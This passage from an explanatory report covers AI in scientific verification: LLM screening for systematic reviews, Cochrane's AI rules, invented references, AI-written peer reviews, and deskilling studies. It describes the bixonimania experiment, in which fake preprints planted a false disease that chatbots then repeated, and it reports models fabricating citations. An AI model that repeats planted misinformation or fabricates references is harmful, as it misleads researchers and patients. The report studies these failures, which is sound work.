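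At these rates, people would miss about seven of 40 relevant studies and otto-SR would miss about one. The developers then had otto-SR redo and update 12 reviews published by Cochrane, an international network known for rigorous medical reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals. The pooled results became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one. A conference abstract, also titled *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, reported that the work took two days and would traditionally take about 12 work-years.

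These results warrant caution. The screening test treated the original reviewers' decisions as correct, but the later part of the study suggests that such reviewers miss many studies. Graduate-level researchers may also do worse than experienced reviewers. Because otto-SR updated the reviews as well as repeating them, some of the extra studies may have been published after the original reviews. The UBC Wiki describes the work as a company's own paper, so the comparison still needs independent confirmation.

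The result for the Cochrane reviews is more convincing than the percentages because two people examined every discrepancy. A model found the additional studies, but people confirmed them, so the pooled results were not the work of AI alone.

Other comparisons show that performance depends heavily on the model and the task. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models on five reviews. In the first round of screening, two models had recall of 90% to 100%, while the third had 77% to 89%. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, GPT-4o kept every study that people finally included in a review of treatments for anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure. It kept 58% to 100% of the records that people had passed at the abstract stage, and people later rejected the rest.

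Extraction seems to be harder than screening. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* reports an accuracy of about 75% for o3 on five trials. The system did worse on numbers than on text, which is a serious weakness because the pooled result is calculated from the numbers. After the developers adjusted the method, GPT-4o reached 96% on a different set of ten trials, about as good as manual extraction. Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, tested models on two questions about liver disease and found them better at screening than at drafting the review. All these tests are small, and several used models that companies have since replaced with better ones.

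A team can use AI for screening and still keep the AI-free check. One person and one AI system each screen all the records, and the team keeps every record that either accepts. If the person misses 18% of the relevant studies and the AI misses 3%, and their errors are independent, together they miss about 0.5%. Even if their errors are not independent, the AI can only add studies to the person's list. Anyone can later remove those additions to see what the review would have concluded without them. This saves no screening time, so it makes most sense for reviews in which a missed study could do real harm.

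### What Cochrane and its partners allow

Cochrane allows authors to use AI in its reviews if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity. They must keep the AI under human oversight and report any use in which it makes or suggests judgements. These rules come from the *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, which Cochrane published in 2025 with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, three publishers of reviews in other fields.

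The four organisations support RAISE, a set of recommendations that explains what this means in practice. Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy, writes in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (2026) that the current advice for every tool based on a large language model is to "proceed with mitigations". Authors must either check the output or test the tool within their own review. Flemyng treats performance claims that come only from a tool's developer as a possible reason not to use the tool. According to Cochrane's summary, the guidance accepts AI search agents for exploring a subject but not for the formal search.

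Flemyng acknowledges that there is no agreement on how good a tool has to be. Cochrane is studying this in CESAR, which compares AI tools with a human-only process in about 15 review updates. It chose the first two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and expected results in late 2026. Cochrane will drop a tool if its recall in screening is below 80%, or if even the top of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. The human reviewers in the otto-SR study had a recall of 81.7%, so they would barely have passed the first test and would probably have failed the second. It would therefore be unfair to reject a tool for missing 5% of studies without measuring how many the human reviewers miss.

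CESAR is more independent than a developer's own test, but it isn't completely independent. In *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of Gartlehner's two employers, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024. Gartlehner has no personal financial interest in either tool.

### A disease that does not exist

Reading papers by hand works only if researchers report their work honestly. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would repeat false medical information. Smithsonian magazine reports that the team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer-reviewed).

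Chatbots began to describe bixonimania as a real condition, even though the preprints about it were obviously fake. Sharp recounts in *In the age of AI, we must double down on the skills* that they included thanks to a colleague at Starfleet Academy and an acknowledgement of funding from the University of Fellowship of the Ring. One even included a statement near the beginning that the whole paper was made up.

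Three researchers at an Indian medical institute then cited the preprints as genuine sources in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. The journal later retracted their article despite their objections.

Anyone who read the first page of the preprint would have discovered the hoax, so this case mostly shows what happens when people cite papers without reading them. Sharp points out that researchers who don't use AI can make the same mistake by copying a reference from a paper they trust. Osmanovic Thunström's team included clues such as Starfleet Academy so that people could spot the fake. Someone who wanted to deceive readers would leave such clues out, and then careful reading might not be enough.

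### Counting invented references

Language models sometimes produce references to papers that don't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched bibliographic databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some genuine references fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the increase in unmatched references since late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. By August 2025, the estimated share of invented references was 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles, and 1.91% in SSRN, an archive of social science preprints. The researchers estimated that the four archives they studied would gain about 147,000 invented references in 2025. When they followed biology preprints to publication, 85% of the invented references remained.

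In a second audit, published in *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues counted papers with fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the rate rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers remained uncorrected.

The two audits disagree widely about the total. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, while Topaz's team identified only 4,046 in over three years of its open-access articles. The totals differ partly because Topaz's team counted individual references it judged to be fabricated, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated a total from the rise in unmatched ones. According to Practical Neurology, the *Lancet* audit also left out references without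 PubMed identifiers and estimated its precision but not its recall. Its count is therefore probably too low, though nobody knows by how much.

Automated audits can also wrongly flag many real citations. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the same paper, which had reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of AI research led nowhere. Most of these failures occurred because software had garbled the references while reading them from PDF files. When İlter took the references from the surveys' source files instead, only 13 of 9,012 (0.14%) were fabricated.

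Nine of those 13 combined parts of real publications with invented details, and two had the correct identifier of the paper they distorted. A program that only tests whether an identifier works would have accepted both. İlter found that detecting the fakes depended on reading the entries, although an AI assistant helped prepare the verdicts.

A person can check a reference without AI by following its link, searching for its title, and looking up the volume and page in the journal's archive. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how reporters at *Nature* did this for 100 publications that an AI tool had picked out as the most suspicious of about 4,000 from 2025. They found that 65 had at least one reference that didn't seem to exist, 22 had been flagged by mistake, and the other 13 were unclear. People made many citation errors before AI, but these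 were usually misspelt names or wrong dates in references to real papers.

A paper may exist but not support the claim, so a person has to read it. This is also why invented references do less damage to systematic reviews than to ordinary ones. Reviewers can't include them in a pooled result because there is no article to copy the numbers from.

### Made-up results and AI-written peer reviews

Made-up data in a real article can end up in a review's pooled result. In 2021 several reviews reported that the drug ivermectin greatly reduced deaths from COVID-19, partly because they included a large Egyptian trial that had appeared as a preprint. Jack Lawrence, a master's student in London, examined the trial and found serious problems, including patients who appeared to have died before it began. The site hosting the preprint withdrew it. After one prominent review excluded the trials suspected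 of fraud, the apparent effect on survival largely disappeared.

None of this required generative AI. But a language model can now write a convincing article and invent a table of patients to go with it, which makes such papers easier to produce. Reviewers who read only the article would have little chance of noticing that the data were invented.

Peer review is supposed to catch some of these problems before publication, but AI now writes part of it. For *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and on AI-generated ones. It classified about 20% of the 2025 reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, as AI-generated, and 12% of those at the journal *Nature Communications*. The detector flagged almost no reviews from 2022 and 2023, so false alarms probably don't explain the rise. However, the AI-generated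 reviews used in training all came from a single model, so the detector may miss reviews written with others. Shen and Wang also cite a survey of 1,600 academics in which more than half had used AI tools while reviewing.

AI-written reviews may still be useful. The organisers of another AI conference added openly labelled AI reviews to the human ones, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. These preferences don't show how many errors the reviews caught, but there is no reason to assume that a tired human reviewer would have caught more. Undisclosed AI use is the larger problem for anyone who wants an AI-free check, because "peer-reviewed" no longer guarantees that a person judged the evidence.

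### Tracing claims, old archives and registered plans

One remedy is to trace each claim to its data. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. A reader could then check one link at a time instead of reconstructing the whole argument. In the hospital drug example, a reader could go from the figure of 0.3 days to the 40 trials, and from each trial to its table of patients.

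AI tools can make this kind of tracing harder. For *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) watched 15 researchers use AI to explore the literature and found that they often had trouble telling where a statement came from. A blueprint would help with that, but it can't show that the patients in the table were real. Someone would also have to make one, and older papers don't have them. Journals could ask for something simpler, such as a mark beside each reference that the authors have read.

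Another remedy is to keep dated copies of the literature from before generative AI became common. If several libraries held identical copies from, say, October 2022, nobody could later slip an AI-written paper into all of them. Readers could check that an older reference was genuine, and researchers could train and test detection tools on text that people almost certainly wrote. But the archive would contain nothing about drugs, viruses or methods discovered since then, so it would become less useful every year. It would also preserve the fraud and honest mistakes of earlier decades, including the Egyptian ivermectin trial, so readers would need an up-to-date list of retractions.

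If a team registers its protocol, the plan for its study, before it starts, readers can check whether it later changed the outcome or the rules for including studies to get a more attractive result. They can also look for trials that were registered but never published, which may have had disappointing results. These checks work equally well whether a person or an AI system did the analysis, and comparing the plan with the article requires only reading.

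But a registration records only what researchers planned to do and doesn't prove that they did it. Registering an imaginary trial takes little more effort than registering a real one, and a language model can write the plan. When a single trial largely determines the result of a review, the reviewers can ask for the anonymised patient records and for confirmation from the hospital or ethics committee that the trial took place. If the researchers refuse or don't reply, the reviewers have to decide whether to leave the trial out. They can at least publish the pooled result with and without it.

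## Whether people keep the skills to check

The AI-free checks described so far depend on people who can do them, such as a crystallographer who can read a density map or an analyst who notices that a merged table has too many rows. If these people retire and nobody replaces them, no one will know how to carry out the checks. The evidence on whether AI makes this more likely is mixed, and most of it comes from outside science.

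### Why written methods are not enough

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi argued that scientists rely on tacit knowledge as well as written descriptions. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, such as riding a bicycle. A paper's description of its method may therefore not be enough for someone to repeat the experiment years later.

Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a measurement that Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat. Physicists at Moscow State University had measured the quality factor, or *Q*, of sapphire, which is higher the less energy a crystal loses as it vibrates. They set a small cylinder of sapphire vibrating and timed how long the vibration took to die away. The formula is

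*Q* = π*fτ*,

where *f* is the number of vibrations per second and *τ* is the time in seconds for the vibration to shrink to 37% of its original size. For example, a crystal with a *Q* of 100 million that vibrates 25,000 times a second has a *τ* of about 21 minutes.

These instructions leave out the hard part. Something has to hold the crystal, and whatever holds it absorbs energy. The losses add up:

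1/*Q*(measured) = 1/*Q*(sapphire) + 1/*Q*(support).

If the sapphire has a *Q* of 400 million and the support alone would limit it to 100 million, the experimenters will measure 80 million. They can't tell from that whether their support is poor, their sapphire is poor or the Russians were wrong. No Western group matched the Russian result until the summer of 1999, and Collins attributes the failures partly to missing tacit knowledge. Scientists in Glasgow succeeded after working alongside a member of the Moscow team. He hung the crystal from a fine thread and knew how to grease the thread, sometimes by running it across the bridge of his nose.

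MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that even a whole technology can be lost in this way. If nuclear weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would to some extent be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the design. In The Independent, they recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

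The United States had a smaller version of this problem in the 2000s, when it needed more of a classified material called Fogbank to refurbish old warheads. It had last made Fogbank in the 1980s and had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Engineers spent years and tens of millions of dollars learning to make it again. One difficulty was that modern purification removed an impurity the material needed. The original workers couldn't have recorded this because they didn't know the impurity mattered.

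In both cases people eventually recovered the skill, so losing tacit knowledge usually makes a check slow and expensive rather than impossible. But a check that takes twenty years is of little use to a regulator who must decide this year whether to approve a drug.

### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem. Automation takes over routine work and leaves people to step in when it fails. These are often the hardest cases, and people are less prepared for them because they no longer get practice from routine work. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) applies this argument to laboratories that use AI. Bainbridge also observed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually learned by running it manually, but their successors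 would not have that experience.

People may get very little practice. In crystallography, only about one new structure in 900 still needs measured phases, so a crystallographer who solves 30 structures a year would meet such a case about once in 30 years.

da Silva and colleagues worry most about young scientists in "self-driving" laboratories, where robots prepare the samples and AI chooses the experiments. These scientists may never learn how a pipette feels when something is wrong, or when to distrust an automated result. This is an argument from experience in other fields, and da Silva and colleagues do not measure anyone's skills.

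In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that used software to interpret its measurements, reported making 41 new inorganic compounds in less than three weeks. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new and that many of the reported discoveries came from errors of analysis or interpretation. Finding these mistakes took people who could interpret the measurements independently. *Nature* later published a correction.

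### Three effects that people call deskilling

People use the word "deskilling" for at least three different effects of AI, and each needs a different test.

| Effect | Who is at risk | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Never acquiring a skill | Newcomers | Those who trained with AI do worse without it than those who trained without AI |
| Losing a skill | Experienced people | They do worse without AI than they did before they began using it |
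| Deferring to the machine while still having the skill | Anyone | They do worse when they see a wrong AI answer than when they see no answer |

Someone who knows how to check a fact but defers to an AI can check properly again as soon as a colleague hides the AI's answer, whereas someone who never learned how may need years of training.

### Newcomers who learn with AI

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment in about fifty mathematics classes at a Turkish high school, which they describe in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. They randomly assigned the classes, with nearly 1,000 students in total, to three ways of practising. One group had only their textbooks and notes. A second could also use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. The third had textbooks, notes and a version of the chatbot that contained the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, with instructions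 to give hints and not answers. Everyone then took an exam on similar problems without books or computers.

| Practised with | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The students with the ordinary chatbot did much better in practice than students who had only books, but scored 17% lower in the exam (95% confidence interval about 3% to 30% lower). The exam difference is about 0.2 standard deviations. The hints prevented most of this harm but didn't raise exam scores above those of the students with only books.

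In the researchers' tests, the ordinary chatbot answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. But its mistakes do not seem to explain most of the harm, because students did not do clearly worse in the exam on the kinds of problem where its reasoning had been wrong. Bastani and colleagues think the main cause was students asking for answers instead of working them out. The students in this group also didn't think they had learned less, so people may not notice when they fail to acquire a skill.

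The study appeared in a journal in 2025 under a more careful title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, points out that the study covered one subject at one school and measured only short-term results.

Adults with some expertise can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, an unfamiliar code library for running several tasks at once, and randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two coding exercises, and the assistant could write the complete solution to both. They then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (*p* = 0.01), and had not finished the exercises significantly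 faster.

The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check AI's work. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks (a median of three, compared with one) and had to fix them on their own. Among those who used the assistant, people who asked it for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged 65% or more on the quiz, while those who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged less than 40%. However, each of these groups had between two and seven members, who chose how to use the assistant, so people who already learned better may have been more likely to ask for explanations. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later.

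Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but the difference between the ChatGPT and tutor groups was not significant.

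*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several more trials. In one, Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them, and the participants improved by almost one standard deviation. In another, Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 participants an AI assistant, then tested everyone without it under supervision. Access to the assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was largest among participants who had asked for explanations. Those who had used the assistant to write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it.

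These results suggest that people learn more when they do the thinking themselves and use AI to explain or criticise than when AI does the thinking for them. Fan considers this a strong candidate explanation, but not an established one. The trials randomly assigned access to AI, or a particular kind of AI help, but could not assign how hard each person thought.

### Experienced doctors after AI arrived

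The most widely cited evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. From then on, the AI was on some days and off others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

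The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

This observational study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't record. Even with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, less than they had found without AI a few months earlier. That difference was not statistically significant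 after adjustment, but it is a reason to suspect that lost skill was not the whole explanation. Venet Osmani, an expert in clinical AI, also warned in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

In June 2026 a Norwegian team that included one of the Polish study's authors published a follow-up with a different design, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

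| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. (The apparent gain for the less experienced group disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.)

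The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. Attention can recover faster than skill, so a temporary loss would fit the explanation Budzyń and colleagues favour, that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

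The Norwegian study can't rule out a lasting loss either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout the study, which could have hidden some harm from AI.

Other evidence from colonoscopy is limited but fairly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. A published comment on that study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, but it compared only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning,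 found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### Deferring to a wrong answer

An older experiment with mammograms gives clearer evidence that people defer to AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious each image looked on a standard scale. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had chosen these ratings themselves and deliberately made 12 of the 40 in the main set wrong.

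When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. The radiologists' skill couldn't have changed from one image to the next, so the wrong suggestions must have misled them, unless those images also happened to be much harder.

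If an AI system is right 99% of the time and a doctor 90% of the time, patients may do better when the doctor defers to the system. But a doctor who always defers adds nothing as a check, however skilled they are. More accurate systems could make this worse, because people who rarely see a wrong answer have less reason to look for one.

### Skills that people dropped and a skill they revived

Scientists have lost many skills without harm to science. Before computers, crystallographers worked out electron density maps by hand, using boxes of paper strips printed with values of sines and cosines. Hardly anyone could do this quickly now, but anyone can write a short conventional program for the same sum and test it on an easy example. Heidari and Mohseni's standard is whether scientists as a community can still explain and contest their results. Scientists can do that without the strips, but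 it would be much harder if they could no longer interpret a density map.

People can also bring a skill back. In 1998, the US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars), when satellite navigation had made it seem unnecessary. It resumed teaching the subject in the 2015–16 academic year because of concern that an enemy could interfere with the satellites.

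This revival was much easier than repeating the sapphire measurement. Almanacs and textbooks explain most of the method, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it because its students needed it for their licences. A laboratory technique that only a few people know has no such backup. A check can also be useful even if it is much less accurate than the tool it checks. A navigator with a sextant can typically find a ship's position to within a mile or two, compared with a few metres for GPS, but that is accurate enough to expose a false GPS signal that puts the ship 50 miles away.

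### What a study of scientists would have to measure

None of these experiments tested whether working scientists can still check findings after years of using AI. The participants were mostly students, programmers and doctors. The 2024 experiment by Brodeur and colleagues included researchers, but it compared teams with and without ChatGPT on a single day, so it could not show whether anyone's skills had changed. In *Who Do You Trust More*, Hong and Drew (2026) worry that early-career scientists will hand over troubleshooting and critical thinking to AI before they have learned to do them. The two neuroscientists may well be right, but they offer no measurements. The surveys that da Silva and colleagues collect ask scientists about their use of AI and their attitudes to it. The Turkish students misjudged their own learning, which is a reason not to rely on such self-reports.

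Fan argues that researchers need to link records of how people use AI to tests of what the same people can do without it, including tests after a delay and on unfamiliar problems. For scientists, the test should be a real checking task. A study could randomly assign new doctoral students in crystallography to build their first structures with or without AI. A year later, all the students would work without AI to look for planted errors in the same density maps. To measure deference to AI, the researchers could repeat the test with AI comments, some of them wrong. Experienced crystallographers would need a separate study that tested them before and after they began using AI and compared them with a group who did not use it.

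The test would need supervision. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Fan also describes an online learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, its students' results improved in unsupervised work but fell in supervised tests.

The study would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each group. They would need about 30 people per group to detect an effect as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found, but 400 per group for an effect the size of that on the Turkish students. Few specialised fields have 800 new doctoral students a year, so the study would probably have to combine several fields or run for several years, during which the AI tools would keep changing.

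Average scores would still leave out part of the answer, because science needs enough people who can do each kind of check but doesn't need everyone to be able to do them all. If 20 of 1,000 crystallographers could still measure phases well, the field could check its structures even if the rest had forgotten how. But the average could stay high while the last few people who knew a rare technique retired. A study would therefore also have to count, for each important technique, how many people can still do it without AI and how many of them are teaching it to others.

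## Proposals for keeping people able to check

Most proposals for keeping science checkable concern what scientists may hand over to AI, and hardly any require a person to repeat a finding without AI. The most detailed proposal is a framework that Heidari and Mohseni published in October 2026. They assume that AI does the main work of science better than people, with fewer mistakes, less bias and less effort.

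Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is competent, but not that it shares people's aims. They want reasons for human involvement that will still hold when models improve, so that their framework doesn't go out of date. *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by contrast, argues that "at this time" AI must not replace human judgement in validating results. A rule based on the weaknesses of current models loses its basis when the models improve.

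### A test for handing a task to AI

The framework has a test with two parts.

1. **Human understanding.** Scientists may hand a task to AI only if their community can still make sense of the results on its own, argue for them and challenge them, and will keep the skills to do so.
2. **Human direction.** Accountable people still decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

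Understanding here includes being able to explain a claim, being able to challenge and reject it, and keeping the necessary skills in use without depending entirely on a particular AI system. Heidari and Mohseni think that heavy reliance on AI weakens people's skills and their ability to challenge claims sooner than it weakens their ability to explain them. The test applies to the community as a whole, so no individual has to understand everything.

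They then apply the test to each phase of research.

| Phase | What AI may do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Suggest questions and hypotheses | A named researcher chooses and answers for the choice |
| Choosing a method | Propose methods and criticise them | Researchers adopt only methods they understand well enough to judge |
| Carrying out the work | Varies by field: it may screen papers for a review, but not replace an ethnographer | Newcomers work without AI until they are competent |
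| Validating the result | Most of the checking, including finding and fixing errors | Researchers understand any fix that changes the result |
| Interpreting it | Offer other readings | Researchers make the final judgement |
| Peer review | Check statistics, code and references | A reviewer whose name the editor knows judges the central argument |
| Replication | All of it | Nothing is compulsory, but doing it by hand is good training |

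The framework's rules on replication are weaker than a demand for AI-free checks. Heidari and Mohseni argue that confirming a result doesn't by itself add to understanding, and that large-scale replication would use up the people available. They value replication by hand mainly because it teaches early-career researchers. A result could therefore count as verified after one AI system found it, a second validated it and a third replicated it. If all three shared an error, nothing in the rules would reveal it. The framework calls for some check that doesn't depend entirely on the systems being checked, but it doesn't require one for any particular finding.

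The rule on literature reviews has a similar gap. Heidari and Mohseni allow AI to find and screen the studies because the understanding lies mainly in the synthesis. But in the earlier hospital drug example, the drug looked effective because two trials were lost in screening. The reviewers could have understood their synthesis perfectly and still reached the wrong conclusion, because they never saw those trials.

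The framework also has an exception for emergencies. If a faster result would save many lives, researchers may delegate even the investigation and interpretation to AI. The stakes must be exceptional, and the people affected or their representatives must decide democratically. The researchers must disclose the decision, and explaining the result must become a priority afterwards.

### Labels, references and live examinations

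A paper that reports a result found by AI would state whether any human can explain why the result holds or whether it has only been verified. A later paper that relies on an unexplained result would have to say so too.

Suppose an AI system predicts that a common blood-pressure drug slows hearing loss, and clinical trials confirm it. Doctors could prescribe the drug at once, and the paper reporting the result would carry the label "verified, not understood". If a biologist then built a theory of the inner ear on this effect, the biologist's paper would have to carry a warning that part of its foundation is unexplained, because the theory might otherwise look better supported than it is. Funders would pay for research to explain such results, starting with those that would do the most harm if they failed.

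Heidari and Mohseni prefer labels to statements about how researchers used AI because other people can test a label. If authors claim to understand a result, a reviewer can ask them to explain it. This works only if somebody asks, and authors could rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote for them, though follow-up questions would make that harder. The labels also don't show whether anyone has checked the result without AI, which a sceptical reader would want to know. Journals could add a line to the label recording this.

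Authors would also mark each reference as core, meaning they have read and understood it, or skimmed, meaning they have only consulted it, perhaps with AI's help. Nobody can directly observe whether an author has read a paper, but one question about its contents can expose a false mark. Researchers who cited the preprints on bixonimania, an invented disease, would have had to admit that they had only skimmed them or explain how they had interpreted the mention of a colleague at Starfleet Academy.

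Early-career researchers would train without AI, choosing questions, carrying out methods, fixing errors and interpreting results themselves until senior colleagues judged them competent. Doctoral programmes would test these skills by having students defend their methods aloud, analyse data live in their qualifying examinations and criticise work they hadn't seen before. Universities would reward supervisors for what their trainees go on to do, and funders would let grants cover time spent on mentoring.

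These examinations would do more to make sure people acquire skills than to keep them from losing those skills later. Established scientists still face job talks, grant panels and reviewers' questions, but these mostly test whether they can explain their work, not whether they could still do it by hand. Airline pilots have to show regularly, usually in a simulator, that they can still fly when systems fail. Heidari and Mohseni propose no similar checks for senior researchers.

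Their own paper includes a disclosure statement. In it, Heidari reports writing the thesis, outline and first draft without AI, then using Anthropic's Claude to find about 120 further works and draft several later passages. Claude also drafted the statement itself from the record of the sessions. A reader can't confirm any of this, but could ask either author to defend the argument in person.

### Where other proposals draw the line

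Branas and Levine (2026), in *AI and authorship*, list what AI may and may not do in work that scientists submit for publication. They want the original question and the final judgement of the evidence to come from people, even if that makes the work somewhat less efficient.

| Task | Heidari and Mohseni | Branas and Levine |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the first idea for a study | AI may suggest it, and a researcher chooses | People only |
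| Analysing data | Depends on the field and on who understands the method | AI may do it |
| Assessing the quality of data | AI may do much of it, as part of validation | People only |
| Replication | AI may do it | A human responsibility |
| Final conclusions | People | People |

Branas and Levine come closer to asking for AI-free checks when they discuss replication, but their position isn't entirely clear. They call replication a human responsibility, yet their list of permitted uses of AI includes "reproducibility testing". One way to reconcile the two is to let AI rerun the original analysis and have people collect the new data. Other distinctions are harder to apply. AI may generate hypotheses but not initial ideas, and it may validate data but not assess data quality, so an editor would often struggle to tell whether a paper's use of AI was permitted.

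Authors would have to disclose each generative AI tool, its version and maker, when they used it and for which tasks. Undisclosed use could lead to correction, rejection or retraction. Editors can detect some violations, such as invented references, but they usually can't detect an idea that came from a chatbot.

According to Heidari and Mohseni, Hochberg and Thrall (2026) argue in *AI will reorganize science. Will research remain a human enterprise?* that science may reorganise itself around AI evaluators, with researchers writing for the system that will score them. To prevent this, journals and conferences would have to keep human judgement compulsory in peer review. An editor can confirm that a reviewer exists and ask them to justify a recommendation, but can't see whether the reviewer or a language model formed the opinion first. The rise in AI-written reviews suggests that many reviewers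 already use such help.

Mathematicians have organised more than most scientists. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, has more than 4,400 signatories. According to the Lorentz Center, the Dutch institute where the idea originated, it holds mathematicians responsible for the correctness, originality and interpretation of their work and asks them to disclose their use of AI. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Tao (2026), issued their own declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, in September.

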